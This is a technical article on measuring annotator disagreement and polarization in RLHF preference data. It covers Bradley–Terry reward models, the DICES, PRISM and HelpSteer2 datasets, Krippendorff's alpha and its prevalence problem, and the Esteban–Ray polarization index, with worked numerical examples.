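# Measuring polarization and disagreement among annotators, and using it in reward models

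## What annotator disagreement is and how a reward model uses it

Annotator disagreement is the variation among the labels that different people give to the same item. An annotator is a person who rates an AI system's responses, or chooses between them, to produce training or evaluation data. An item can be one response, a pair of responses to a prompt, or a whole conversation. If the item has a checkable answer, a dissenting label is usually a mistake. But many items have no such answer, and annotators can read them carefully and still disagree about how long or blunt a reply should be, or whether a chatbot should have answered at all.

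These labels influence how chatbots behave. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good responses that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual next stage, which uses comparisons because people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Developers fit a reward model to annotators' comparisons, so that it turns a prompt and a response into a single score. They then train the language model against that score. Some tasks don't need annotators, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and another AI model can judge responses at lower cost. But automatic checks capture only a narrow kind of quality, and Liu and colleagues conclude that human feedback remains necessary for subjective tasks, where people also have the most room to disagree.

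### Collecting the judgments

Most of this feedback consists of pairwise choices, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a choice shows which response an annotator prefers but not how strongly. The recorded choice can be the same whether the annotator would accept either response or finds one of them useless. Some projects therefore allow ties or ask annotators whether the response they chose is slightly or significantly better.

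Annotators can instead rate each response separately, for instance from 1 to 5. Subtracting one rating from the other shows which response an annotator prefers and roughly how strongly, but ratings can't be recovered from choices. However, people use scales differently. If one annotator's 4 is another's 3, the data will show a disagreement between two people who hold the same view. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, while accepting that they bring some extra noise and are harder to compare between people than rankings.

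### From choices to a reward

A reward model needs some assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the rewards of responses A and B to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 1 gives it 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself.

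Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and adjust the network to lower the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

If the network puts the winner ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 and the correction to the reward difference is small. If it puts the winner behind by 1, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong. With ratings, the network can instead learn to predict the rating directly, using the squared error of the prediction as the loss. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained their reward models this way in *HelpSteer2*.

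There are two main ways to use the finished scores. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The more thorough way is to retrain the language model to maximize its expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit the reward model's errors.

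Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off. The retrained model's probability for a response is its old probability times e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses were equally likely before and one has a reward d higher than the other, the odds in its favor afterwards are e^(d/τ) to 1. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption and so treats disagreement the same way.

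### One item, ten annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of an item on which people disagree. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and lists factors to consider, and the other is 53 words long. Suppose seven of ten people prefer the long response and three prefer the short one.

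A majority vote discards the three dissenting votes and records only that the long response beat the short one, as it would if all ten annotators had agreed. If d is the long response's reward minus the short response's, the loss is −log σ(d), which is 0.36 at d = 0.85 and 0.05 at d = 3. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the two scores further apart until it ends or the effect of other items counteracts the push.

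With pooled labels, every annotator's label becomes a training example of its own. The item now supplies seven examples in which the long response wins and three in which it loses, and the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d).

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The dissenting labels keep the preferred response's lead, d, from growing beyond that value. Training on a single example with a soft label, meaning a target of 70% instead of a winner, gives the same result.

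The value of τ determines how much of the split remains in the chatbot's responses. If two responses were equally likely at first, a lead of 0.85 produces odds of 7 to 3 when τ = 1, which matches the annotators' split. When τ = 0.1, the same lead produces odds of about 4,800 to 1. So a reward model can represent the split perfectly, and a language model trained on it may still almost never give the short answer.

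Pooling also keeps the proportions and drops the names, and the Bradley–Terry model then puts its own reading on the proportions. It treats the 70% as the behaviour of interchangeable people who all see the same modest advantage in the long response and choose with some randomness. Liu and colleagues call this the assumption of homogeneous feedback. A common refinement gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward difference, so that some people follow the shared ranking more closely than others, but the ranking is still a shared one. The truth may be quite different. Perhaps seven people firmly want detail and three firmly want brevity, and all ten would choose the same way tomorrow. A count of seven to three fits both stories. (If the camps were five and five, pooled training would settle on a tie that none of the ten had reported.)

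### Size and structure

Disagreement has a size, usually called dispersion, and a structure. Dispersion is how far the labels spread, and structure is the pattern they make. The table shows four patterns, each from ten annotators rating one response from 1 to 5. The last column gives a simple measure of dispersion, the average gap between two annotators' ratings.

| Pattern | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average rating | Average gap |
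|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter around a shared view | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
| Broad range of opinion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.78 |
| Two opposed camps | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.78 |
| Small dissenting minority | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.60 |

Scatter occurs when annotators hold roughly the same opinion but differ in attention, mood or use of the scale. In a broad range of opinion, annotators hold different views, but no gap separates them. Polarization in the strict sense means that opinions form a few sizeable groups, with similar views within each group and very different views between groups, such as two opposed camps with no one in the middle.

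Ordinary data cleaning removes a dissenting minority more easily than any other pattern of disagreement. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, give the example of coded hate speech that only members of the targeted group recognize. Most annotators see nothing wrong with the comment, so a majority vote discards the labels of the few who understood it.

The size of the disagreement alone cannot separate these patterns. The broad range and the two camps have the same average gap, 1.78, although ratings are spread continuously in the first and split into two opposing groups in the second. The average rating cannot separate them all either, since it is 4.0 for both the scatter and the dissenting minority. A reward model that learns ratings by squared error would be trained toward 4.0 for both of those responses, even with every label pooled, because the mean minimizes squared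 error.

### Two levels of structure

The table shows how labels are distributed on a single item, meaning the share of annotators who gave each possible label. A camp is a set of annotators who take the same side across many items, whether or not they share a demographic trait, so a single item cannot show whether the five low ratings in the third row come from a camp.

Suppose ten annotators judge the same twenty items, each a pair of responses, and split five to five on every item. If the same five people vote together every time, 20 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree on all twenty items and the other 25 never agree. If the sides are reshuffled at random for each item, any two annotators agree on about nine of the twenty. Both cases have the same label distribution on every item and the same overall agreement rate, 44%, so telling them apart requires a record of which annotator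 gave each label.

The same distinction appears in earlier research on public opinion. In *Partisans without constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2007) note that researchers commonly measured political polarization by how much answers on one issue varied, and that by this measure Americans' attitudes had not become more varied over two or three decades. They proposed looking for rising correlations between people's attitudes on different issues. These correlations can rise, sorting an electorate into sides, without any single question dividing it more than before.

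### The main datasets

What a dataset can show about disagreement depends on how many people judged each item and whether the same people also judged other items together. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. That is enough for a majority vote but very few for estimating how ratings are distributed.

In **HelpSteer2**, at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Two more joined when the first three differed on helpfulness by more than 2 points, for an average of 3.41 annotators per response. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three annotators in closest agreement and removed about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings were still too far apart, so the release understates disagreement. Zhang and colleagues later published the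 individual annotations. About 1,000 people rated responses, but few of them rated many of the same items, which makes it hard to identify groups of annotators with similar views.

In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two of the annotators as experts and the other two as crowd workers. Annotators could declare a tie or call the winner slightly or significantly better. Zhang and colleagues found that they diverged on about 39% of pairs.

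**DICES** contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, all judged by the same 123 American raters, of whom 104 passed the quality checks. This second part is the best of these datasets for studying which raters agree with each other, because every rater judged every conversation.

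For **PRISM**, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. Each rating links to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. But participants rated replies to prompts they wrote themselves, so PRISM has many ratings from each person and usually only one person's ratings of each item.

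A newer dataset, Community Alignment, supplies some of the missing overlap, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built it partly because language models tend to produce responses that lean the same way, and annotators can only disagree over the responses they are shown. Adding annotators does not fix this. When the team drew sets of four responses by ordinary sampling, only 15% of the sets, averaged across 21 models, included at least one that fitted traditional or religious values. An annotator who wanted such a response could not show that preference when the set had none, so the labels would record less disagreement than there was.

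## Measuring how much annotators disagree: entropy, variance and Krippendorff's alpha

Two responses in the earlier table of rating patterns both average 4.0. The first got two 3s, six 4s and two 5s, which is scatter around a shared view. The second got two 1s, two 4s and six 5s, which shows a small dissenting minority. Whether the second response counts as more disputed than the first depends on the measure.

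### Measures for a single item

Entropy is the average unpredictability of a label drawn at random from the label distribution. If p_k is the share of annotators who gave label k, then

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

Unanimity gives an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two labels gives 1 bit, and an even spread over five labels gives 2.32 bits. For the first response the shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.37 bits. The second response has the same shares and the same entropy, even though two annotators put it at the bottom of the scale, because entropy does not depend on the order of the labels. Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, decided against mutual information, a measure built from entropies, for this reason. Their four labels ran from acceptable through inappropriate and offensive to violent, and they wanted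 confusing the two extremes to count for more than confusing neighbouring labels.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean rating. For the first response, four of the ten ratings are one step from the mean of 4, so the variance is 4/10 = 0.4. For the second, two ratings are three steps below the mean and six are one step above, so the variance is (2 × 9 + 6 × 1)/10 = 2.4. Unlike entropy, variance reflects how far the dissenters are from the other annotators, but it treats all steps on the scale as equal. With the hate-speech labels coded from 1 to 4, a comment split evenly between acceptable and inappropriate has a variance of 0.25, as does one split evenly between offensive and violent. If the analyst codes violent as 6 instead, the second comment's variance rises to 2.25, even though the annotators' labels are the same.

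Average pairwise disagreement makes this choice explicit. The analyst takes every pair of annotators who judged the item, measures the distance between their two labels, and averages the distances. If the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, both responses score 0.62, because 28 of the 45 pairs disagree on each response. If the distance is the gap between the ratings, the scores are the average gaps from the earlier table, 0.71 and 1.60. With the squared gap, the scores are 0.89 and 5.33, which is twice the variance multiplied by a small-sample correction of 10/9.

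Entropy and variance also have a direct meaning in training. When seven of ten annotators prefer the longer answer about necklaces, the entropy is 0.88 bits, or 0.61 in the natural-logarithm units of the Bradley–Terry loss. That is the lowest average loss any reward model can reach on those ten pooled labels. For a model that learns ratings by squared error, the corresponding floor is the variance. (Entropy comes out too low on average when an item has only a few annotators.)

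### From one item to a dataset

Pairwise disagreement averaged over all items is hard to compare between datasets, because the agreement expected by chance varies. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people who label at random agree on half the items if there are two equally likely categories and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement is even higher when one category is used much more than the others. If two people label at random and each picks the first of two categories 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items.

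Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Observed disagreement, D_o, is the average distance between two labels for the same item. Expected disagreement, D_e, is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree. It is 0 when observed disagreement equals expected disagreement, which means the labels carry no information about the items. It is negative when observed disagreement is greater than expected disagreement.

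Artstein and Poesio show that the formula for alpha comes from the analysis of variance. For numerical ratings, the analysis compares the variance within items to the variance of all ratings together. If annotators agree perfectly, ratings vary only between items and the within-item variance is 0. If the ratings are unrelated to the items, the two variances are equal. One minus the ratio of within-item variance to total variance is therefore 1 at perfect agreement and 0 at chance. Each variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of ratings, taken over same-item pairs for the within-item variance and over all pairs for the total variance. The halves cancel, which leaves a ratio of two average squared differences. This ratio does not require a mean, so the analyst can replace the squared difference with another distance and use alpha for labels that are not numbers.

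### Choosing a distance and handling missing labels

There are three common choices of distance:

- The nominal distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for any others. It suits categories without an order.
- The interval distance is the squared difference between two ratings, and like variance it assumes equal steps.
- The ordinal distance uses only the order. It counts the labels in the dataset that fall between the two ratings, adds half of those at each end, and squares the total.

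The ordinal distance therefore depends on how annotators used the scale. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers assigned nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s. The distance between 1 and 2 is (4.5 + 6.5)² = 121, while the distance between 4 and 5 is (2.5 + 1.5)² = 16, because the observers used 4 and 5 less often. For these data, alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval.

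The gap can be much wider. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five observers judge from 40 newspaper articles whether a political challenger looked like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 with the ordinal distance and 0.48 with the nominal one, because most disagreements were between adjacent categories. An alpha reported without its distance is close to meaningless, and an analyst should choose the distance before seeing the result. The distance is harder to choose for labels such as free-text translations or boxes drawn on images. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, tried alpha on seven such tasks and found that the value that marks acceptable agreement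 varied greatly with the task and the distance.

Alpha can also be computed when labels are missing, which matters because few datasets have every annotator judge every item. D_o weights each item's average pairwise distance by the item's number of labels. An item with a single label has no pair to compare, so it is excluded from both D_o and D_e. In Krippendorff's example, the four observers gave 41 of the 48 possible labels for twelve items. One of the 41 was the only label on its item, so the calculation uses 40.

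Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa are older measures that start from agreement instead of disagreement, but they correct for chance as alpha does. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. Fleiss' kappa handles more annotators and estimates chance agreement from their pooled labels. With the nominal distance, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa, and the small difference disappears as the dataset grows. For two annotators, alpha matches Scott's pi, the two-annotator measure that Fleiss extended. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) incorrectly equates two-annotator alpha with Cohen's kappa.

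The difference matters when one annotator is harsher than another. Cohen's kappa counts part of the resulting disagreement as expected, whereas all of it lowers alpha. Alpha is the better choice when other people will label more items, since they may be harsh or lenient too. The choice makes little difference with many annotators. In a study with 18 of them, Artstein and Poesio found that alpha and a version based on each annotator's habits never differed beyond the third decimal place.

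### The same split with three different alphas

Suppose ten annotators answer yes or no on each of 100 items and split 9–1 every time. On every item, nine of the 45 pairs of annotators disagree, so the observed disagreement D_o is 0.2, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. But alpha also depends on which answer the majority gives on each item.

| Items on which the majority says yes | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
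|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.11 |

In the first row, the dataset holds 500 yes labels and 500 no labels, so two labels drawn at random differ half the time, and α = 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. In the last row, it holds 900 yes labels and 100 no labels, so two random labels differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, less often than two labels for the same item, which differ 20% of the time. Every item got exactly one no, so no two annotators agreed on a no, and the no labels don't show how the items differ.

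This dependence on how common each label is is called the prevalence problem, and it can arise solely from how choices are recorded. Suppose the 100 items are pairs of responses, one from an old model and one from a new model, and nine of ten annotators prefer the new model's response every time. The developer randomizes the left-right order for each pair but shows every annotator the same order. If the developer records each choice as "left" or "right", the majority will choose left on about half the items and alpha will be about 0.6. Recording the same choices as "old" or "new" gives an alpha of −0.11.

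Kralj Novak and colleagues found the problem in real data. Their annotators labelled English YouTube comments on the four-step hate-speech scale, and the team then merged the labels into two classes in two different ways. When they separated acceptable comments from everything else, annotators agreed 80% of the time and alpha was 0.59. When they separated violent comments instead, agreement rose to 98%, but alpha fell slightly to 0.54. Violent comments were so rare that expected disagreement fell along with observed disagreement, so the tenfold drop in the disagreement rate can't be inferred from the two alphas.

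### Where 0.667 and 0.8 come from

Reports often compare alpha with two thresholds: 0.8 for reliable data and 0.667 for data that support only tentative conclusions. Both thresholds come from content analysis, a branch of social science in which researchers classify newspaper articles, broadcasts or speeches by written rules. Krippendorff introduced alpha in that field in the late 1960s to measure agreement among trained analysts, according to the Annenberg School for Communication (2023). Artstein and Poesio trace the thresholds to his 1980 textbook and to a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta that brought them into computational linguistics. They note that Krippendorff offered the lower figure very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

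Some later sources repeat the thresholds without this caution. Toloka's documentation of *alpha_krippendorff* (2023), a function in a library for crowdsourced labels, says that anything below 0.667 suggests unreliable annotation, whatever the task. Other fields use different thresholds. Many medical researchers follow a scale that calls values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial.

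For subjective labels, even one person labeling the same items twice may not reach an alpha of 0.8. Kralj Novak and colleagues had every annotator of the Slovenian tweets label some tweets twice. Alpha was 0.79 between an annotator's first and second labels and 0.60 between different annotators. A team that required 0.8 would have rejected these labels, even though the annotators were about as consistent with themselves as the task allowed.

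Sampling error complicates the comparison further. Hayes and Krippendorff recomputed alpha on 10,000 random resamples of their newspaper judgments and got a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81 around the estimate of 0.76. Alpha for those data is fairly safely above a threshold of 0.7 and very probably below 0.8.

### Reliability and division

The thresholds make sense for Krippendorff's purpose. He calls data reliable if a different set of people following the same written instructions would produce the same data. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a text-analysis program, he asks for annotators who work independently and whose qualifications are common enough to make them "freely replaceable". He attributes disagreement to ambiguous instructions, unequal qualifications or uncommon prejudices. A researcher counting how often newspapers called a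 candidate a sure loser has good reason to treat all of these as faults, because the count should not depend on who read the articles.

A developer who collects preferences wants to know what different people like. If three annotators in ten prefer brief answers, their labels correctly reflect their own taste, and a different ten people might well split differently. Braylan and colleagues distinguish objective tasks, where high agreement is usually a goal, from subjective tasks, where it is not.

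Alpha can be badly misleading about how divided annotators are, though many people read a low alpha as deep division and a high one as consensus. In the unanimous-majority dataset, where annotators split 9–1 for yes on every item, 20% of pairs disagree and alpha is −0.11. If annotators instead split 8–2 on every item and the majority says yes on half of them, 36% of pairs disagree, but alpha is higher, at 0.29.

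Adding easy questions can also hide a division among annotators, because it raises alpha without changing how much they disagree on the contested questions. If annotators split 5–5 on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, alpha is −0.11. Adding 400 questions on which everyone agrees, with yes the correct answer for half of them, raises alpha to 0.78.

The misreading does practical harm when a team treats a low alpha as a defect to repair. It can raise alpha by dropping the items people dispute, by dismissing annotators who often dissent, or by keeping only the closest labels for each item, as the makers of HelpSteer2 did. Each step can remove careless labels, but each also removes sincere minority views, and alpha rises either way. Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data instead of merely to accept or reject an annotation scheme, since one overall coefficient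 can mask differences between items and between annotators. (Alpha is also blind to camps that stay the same from item to item.)

A high alpha also does not guarantee that a model will learn well from the labels. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of machine learning success. Models could learn from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random, but when the disagreements followed a pattern, models could learn that pattern, and training suffered even when agreement was high.

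### The dispute over chance correction

Some critics reject alpha even as a measure of reliability. Zhao (2011), in *When to use Scott’s π or Krippendorff's α, if ever?*, argues that its correction fits only annotators who first commit to a fixed quota of each label and then assign as many labels as possible at random. You can picture D_e this way, since it shuffles the observed labels among the items. Real annotators read the items, and Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, describe their guessing as involuntary and reluctant. They attribute the strange results of chance-corrected measures to this mismatch. On this view, the negative alpha in the 9–1 example is absurd because the formula attributes all the agreement to luck, even though nine people in ten gave the same answer every time.

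Several other measures estimate chance agreement differently. Bennett's S assumes that random annotators pick every category equally often, which gives 0.6 in all three rows of the table. S also depends on how many categories the form offers. If annotators could have chosen among five labels and used only two, S would rise to 0.75 with no change in anyone's judgment. In Gwet's AC1, the estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided. AC1 therefore rises from 0.60 when the majority says yes on half the items to 0.76 when it says yes on all of them, while alpha falls. James notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels report AC1 next to kappa.

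The argument for alpha is that reliability means being able to tell items apart. Artstein and Poesio argue that when nearly every item falls into one category, careless annotators who always choose it will agree almost perfectly. High agreement then doesn't show that anyone read the items, and the only test is whether annotators pick out the same rare cases. Artstein and Poesio show that when one category is rare, the chance-corrected score is roughly the probability that a second annotator will confirm a first annotator's rare label. The developer of a safety filter needs to know this probability. If two annotators each flag 1% of conversations as dangerous but never the same ones, they agree on 98% of conversations, but that agreement is useless for training the filter.

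The defence also holds despite the point about quotas. D_e is useful even if nobody labels at random, because it also describes how much labels for different items differ. Braylan and colleagues calculate it from pairs of such labels. Alpha then compares disagreement about the same item with the variety of labels across items, and a low value can mean that the items were too alike for the labels to distinguish them.

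Part of the dispute is over what "reliability" means. *Do not force agreement* (2016) accuses Krippendorff of redefining the word arbitrarily and says that he once treated it as a synonym for agreement. The critics are right that alpha can be badly misleading if reliability means how often annotators agree, but the negative alpha is correct if reliability means whether the labels distinguish the items in a way that other people could reproduce. Under either definition, alpha does not measure how divided people are.

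### Which measure to report

Alpha is the right measure when annotators should all reach the same answer, such as whether a response contains a factual error or breaks a written rule. It is most useful in a pilot, when the instructions can still be clarified if alpha is low. A report of alpha should include the distance function, the number of annotators per item, the share of each label and a confidence interval. For yes-or-no labels where one answer is rare, it should also give the raw agreement rate and how often a second annotator agrees when one gives the rare label.

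For preferences and other matters of taste, the main figure should be a measure of dispersion that suits the labels. Entropy and the nominal pairwise rate work for unordered choices, such as picking the best of four responses. The pairwise rate is easier to explain because it is the chance that two annotators differ, while entropy indicates how much loss will remain when a model trains on the choices. For ratings, the average gap is easier to read than the variance and gives less weight to a single extreme label, but variance suits a reward model trained with squared error. If the steps on the scale are clearly unequal, publishing the counts for each rating is safer than relying on either number.

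James advises reporting agreement and dispersion together. Dispersion adds little, though, when annotators choose between two options shown in random order and their choices are recorded as left or right. Expected disagreement is then about 0.5, so alpha is about one minus twice the disagreement rate.

A dataset's average disagreement should also be reported with its spread across items. An average pairwise disagreement of 0.2 can come from 100 items that all split 9–1, or from 100 items of which 36 split 5–5 and 64 are unanimous. In the first dataset, a majority vote overrules one annotator in ten on every item. In the second, it overrules nobody on the 64 unanimous items, and the other 36 have no majority.

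## Measuring polarization with the Esteban–Ray index

In the earlier table of rating patterns, a broad range of opinion and two opposed camps have the same average gap, 1.78. Economists had the same problem with incomes, because standard measures of inequality grow with the distances between people whether or not people cluster together. In *On the Measurement of Polarization*, Ray and Esteban (1994) developed the Esteban–Ray index, which depends on both distance and clustering. They too define polarization as a few sizeable groups whose members are similar to each other and far from the other groups, so isolated individuals count for little.

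In Esteban and Ray's first example, people are spread evenly over the positions 1 to 10. Those from 1 to 5 then move to 3, and those from 6 to 10 move to 8. The population now forms two blocs, which fits the description of polarization much better. But its variance has fallen from 8.25 to 6.25, because the people at the extremes moved inward.

### From antagonism to a formula

The index adds up the antagonism that each person feels toward every other person. In the model, antagonism has two sources. Alienation grows with the distance between two people's positions, and identification grows with the number of people who share one's own position. If π_i people hold position y_i, and each of them feels antagonism θ(π_i, d) toward a person at distance d, then polarization is

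P = Σ_i Σ_j π_i π_j θ(π_i, |y_i − y_j|).

This leaves θ almost entirely open. Ray and Esteban narrow it down with an invariance condition and three axioms. The invariance condition, Condition H, requires that if one population is at least as polarized as another, multiplying both population sizes by the same number does not reverse the order. Each axiom describes a change within a population of three groups and requires that the change raise polarization.

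- Merging (Axiom 1): a large group stands at one end, and two much smaller groups of equal size stand close together, far away from it. The two small groups merge at the point halfway between them.
- Moving outward (Axiom 2): a large group stands at one end and a smaller one at the other, with a third group between them, nearer to the smaller. The third group moves nearer still to the smaller one.
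- Emptying the middle (Axiom 3): two equal groups stand at the ends and a third stands exactly halfway. People leave the middle in equal numbers for the two ends.

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, note that the merging axiom needed a later correction before the main theorem was valid. With that correction, one family of measures satisfies all the requirements:

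P = K Σ_i Σ_j π_i^(1+α) π_j |y_i − y_j|.

K is a positive constant that sets the units, and α, which is above 0 and at most about 1.6, sets how much group size matters. For annotators, π_i can be the share who gave rating y_i. The calculations below use shares and K = 1 unless otherwise noted.

With α = 0, Ray and Esteban's example gives 3.3 for the even spread and 2.5 for the two blocs, so the index falls, as variance does. With α = 1, each person's antagonism is multiplied by the share of people at that person's own position. That share is 0.1 in the even spread and 0.5 in the blocs, so the index rises from 0.33 to 1.25. The weight on group size does all the work, and a small weight is enough: the blocs score higher for any α above about 0.17. (With α = 1 the index also separates the two rating patterns that share an average gap of 1.78, giving 0.32 for the even spread and 0.46 for the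 camps.)

The value α = 0 lies just outside the permitted range. At that value, the index is the average gap, except that it also pairs each annotator with themselves, which turns 1.78 into 1.60 for ten people. The merging axiom rules out α = 0. Suppose six annotators rate a response 1, two rate it 4 and two rate it 5, and the last four then settle on 4.5. With α = 0, the index drops from 1.76 to 1.68 because the small disagreement among the four has disappeared. With α = 1, it rises from 0.69 to 0.84 because the four now form a single group opposed to the six.

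The upper limit on α comes from the axiom that polarization must rise when people move from the middle to both ends in equal numbers. Suppose twelve of twenty annotators rate a response 3, four rate it 1, and four rate it 5. Two people then leave the middle, one for each end. With α = 1, the index rises from 0.45 to 0.50. If α were 2, it would fall from 0.20 to 0.19, because the large middle group would lose more identification than the ends gained.

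### Whole people and curved distances

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol identify what each requirement in the theorem contributes. Condition H alone implies that antagonism has the form θ = π^α f(d), where π is group size and f is some function of the distance d. Given that form, the merging axiom is equivalent to α being above 0. The axiom about moving outward is equivalent to f being convex, which means that each further step of distance adds at least as much alienation as the step before. The axiom about emptying the middle restricts which values of α can be combined with which f.

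None of this requires alienation to be proportional to distance. Proportionality follows only if we treat people as infinitely divisible, so that groups can be arbitrarily small. Two tiny groups gain almost no identification when they merge, so polarization can rise, as the merging axiom requires, only if the large group's alienation does not fall. The large group must therefore feel at least as alienated from the merged group at the midpoint as from the two separate groups on either side of it, which makes f concave. Since f must also be convex, it is a straight line. But a real group has at least one person, so the gain from merging cannot get arbitrarily close to zero, and f can curve upward. With α = 1, f can be any continuous, convex, nondecreasing function that is 0 at distance 0 and positive at every positive distance.

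Squared distance is one such function, and Crespo and Raventós-Pujol find that it satisfies the axioms for α up to about 1.9. With α = 0, squared distance gives twice the variance. Variance and the average gap therefore belong to the same broad family as the polarization indices, but the merging axiom excludes both.

The choice of f can reverse a ranking. One of Crespo and Raventós-Pujol's counterexamples can be adapted to twelve annotators who rate a response on a slider from 0 to 100. Four choose 0, four choose 50 and four choose 100. Then the four at 50 move to 1, 2, 98 and 99, one to each. Nearly anyone would call the result more polarized, since the ratings now form two tight clusters at opposite ends of the scale. But with α = 1, the Esteban–Ray index falls from 14.8 to 12.5. In the original example, the index gives this odd ranking for every α from 0.3 upward. With squared distance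 and α = 1, the twelve annotators' score rises from 1,111 to 1,234. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol find that squared distance ranks their original example correctly at every α up to 1.6.

They attribute this to the constant effect of distance, which cannot make up for the larger number of groups. Squaring corrects the ranking, but an annotator at 1 still has no identification with four annotators at 0. Rounding the slider positions to the nearest 10 fixes this problem. The twelve annotators then form two groups of six at 0 and 100, and the ordinary index rises from 14.8 to 25.

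### The continuous version

Ray and Esteban's formula takes for granted that someone has already sorted people into groups. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, name this as a practical defect and add a conceptual one, an "unpleasant discontinuity" that arises because the population sits on separate points. Their version replaces the counts with a density f, a smooth curve whose height shows how concentrated people are around each position:

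P_α = ∫∫ f(x)^(1+α) f(y) |x − y| dy dx.

Its axioms concern symmetric humps in the density. A "squeeze" pulls a hump toward its center without changing the number of people in it.

- Squeezing the only hump in a population cannot raise polarization.
- Squeezing the two outer humps of three cannot lower it.
- Sliding the two inner humps of four outward, toward the outer ones, must raise it.
- Multiplying two populations by the same number cannot reverse their order, as in Condition H.

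These axioms, together with the identification–alienation model, give the formula above with α between 0.25 and 1. The limits come from the squeezes. Squeezing the outer humps reduces the distances inside each one, so identification must have enough weight to make up for the loss, and α cannot be below 0.25. When there is only one hump, the loss of distance has to win, and α cannot be above 1. (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol suspect that this theorem also depends on divisible people and that more indices would satisfy the axioms without that assumption.)

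The continuous version of the index can be estimated from a sample. For each person in the sample, the analyst estimates the density at that person's position, raises it to the power α, and multiplies it by the person's average distance from everyone else. The average of these products estimates P_α. In large samples, the estimate's error is approximately normal and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so the analyst can compute a standard error and test whether one population is more polarized than another.

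Duclos and colleagues applied this to household incomes in 21 countries, and about 90% of the comparisons between countries were statistically significant. In the data from 1989 to 1992, the United States and the United Kingdom had almost the same inequality, ranking nineteenth and eighteenth from the bottom. With α = 1, the United Kingdom ranked nineteenth in polarization and the United States ninth. British incomes had a peak at about 40% of the mean, while the American distribution was flat over a wide range. The Czech Republic had the lowest inequality but ranked eleventh in polarization.

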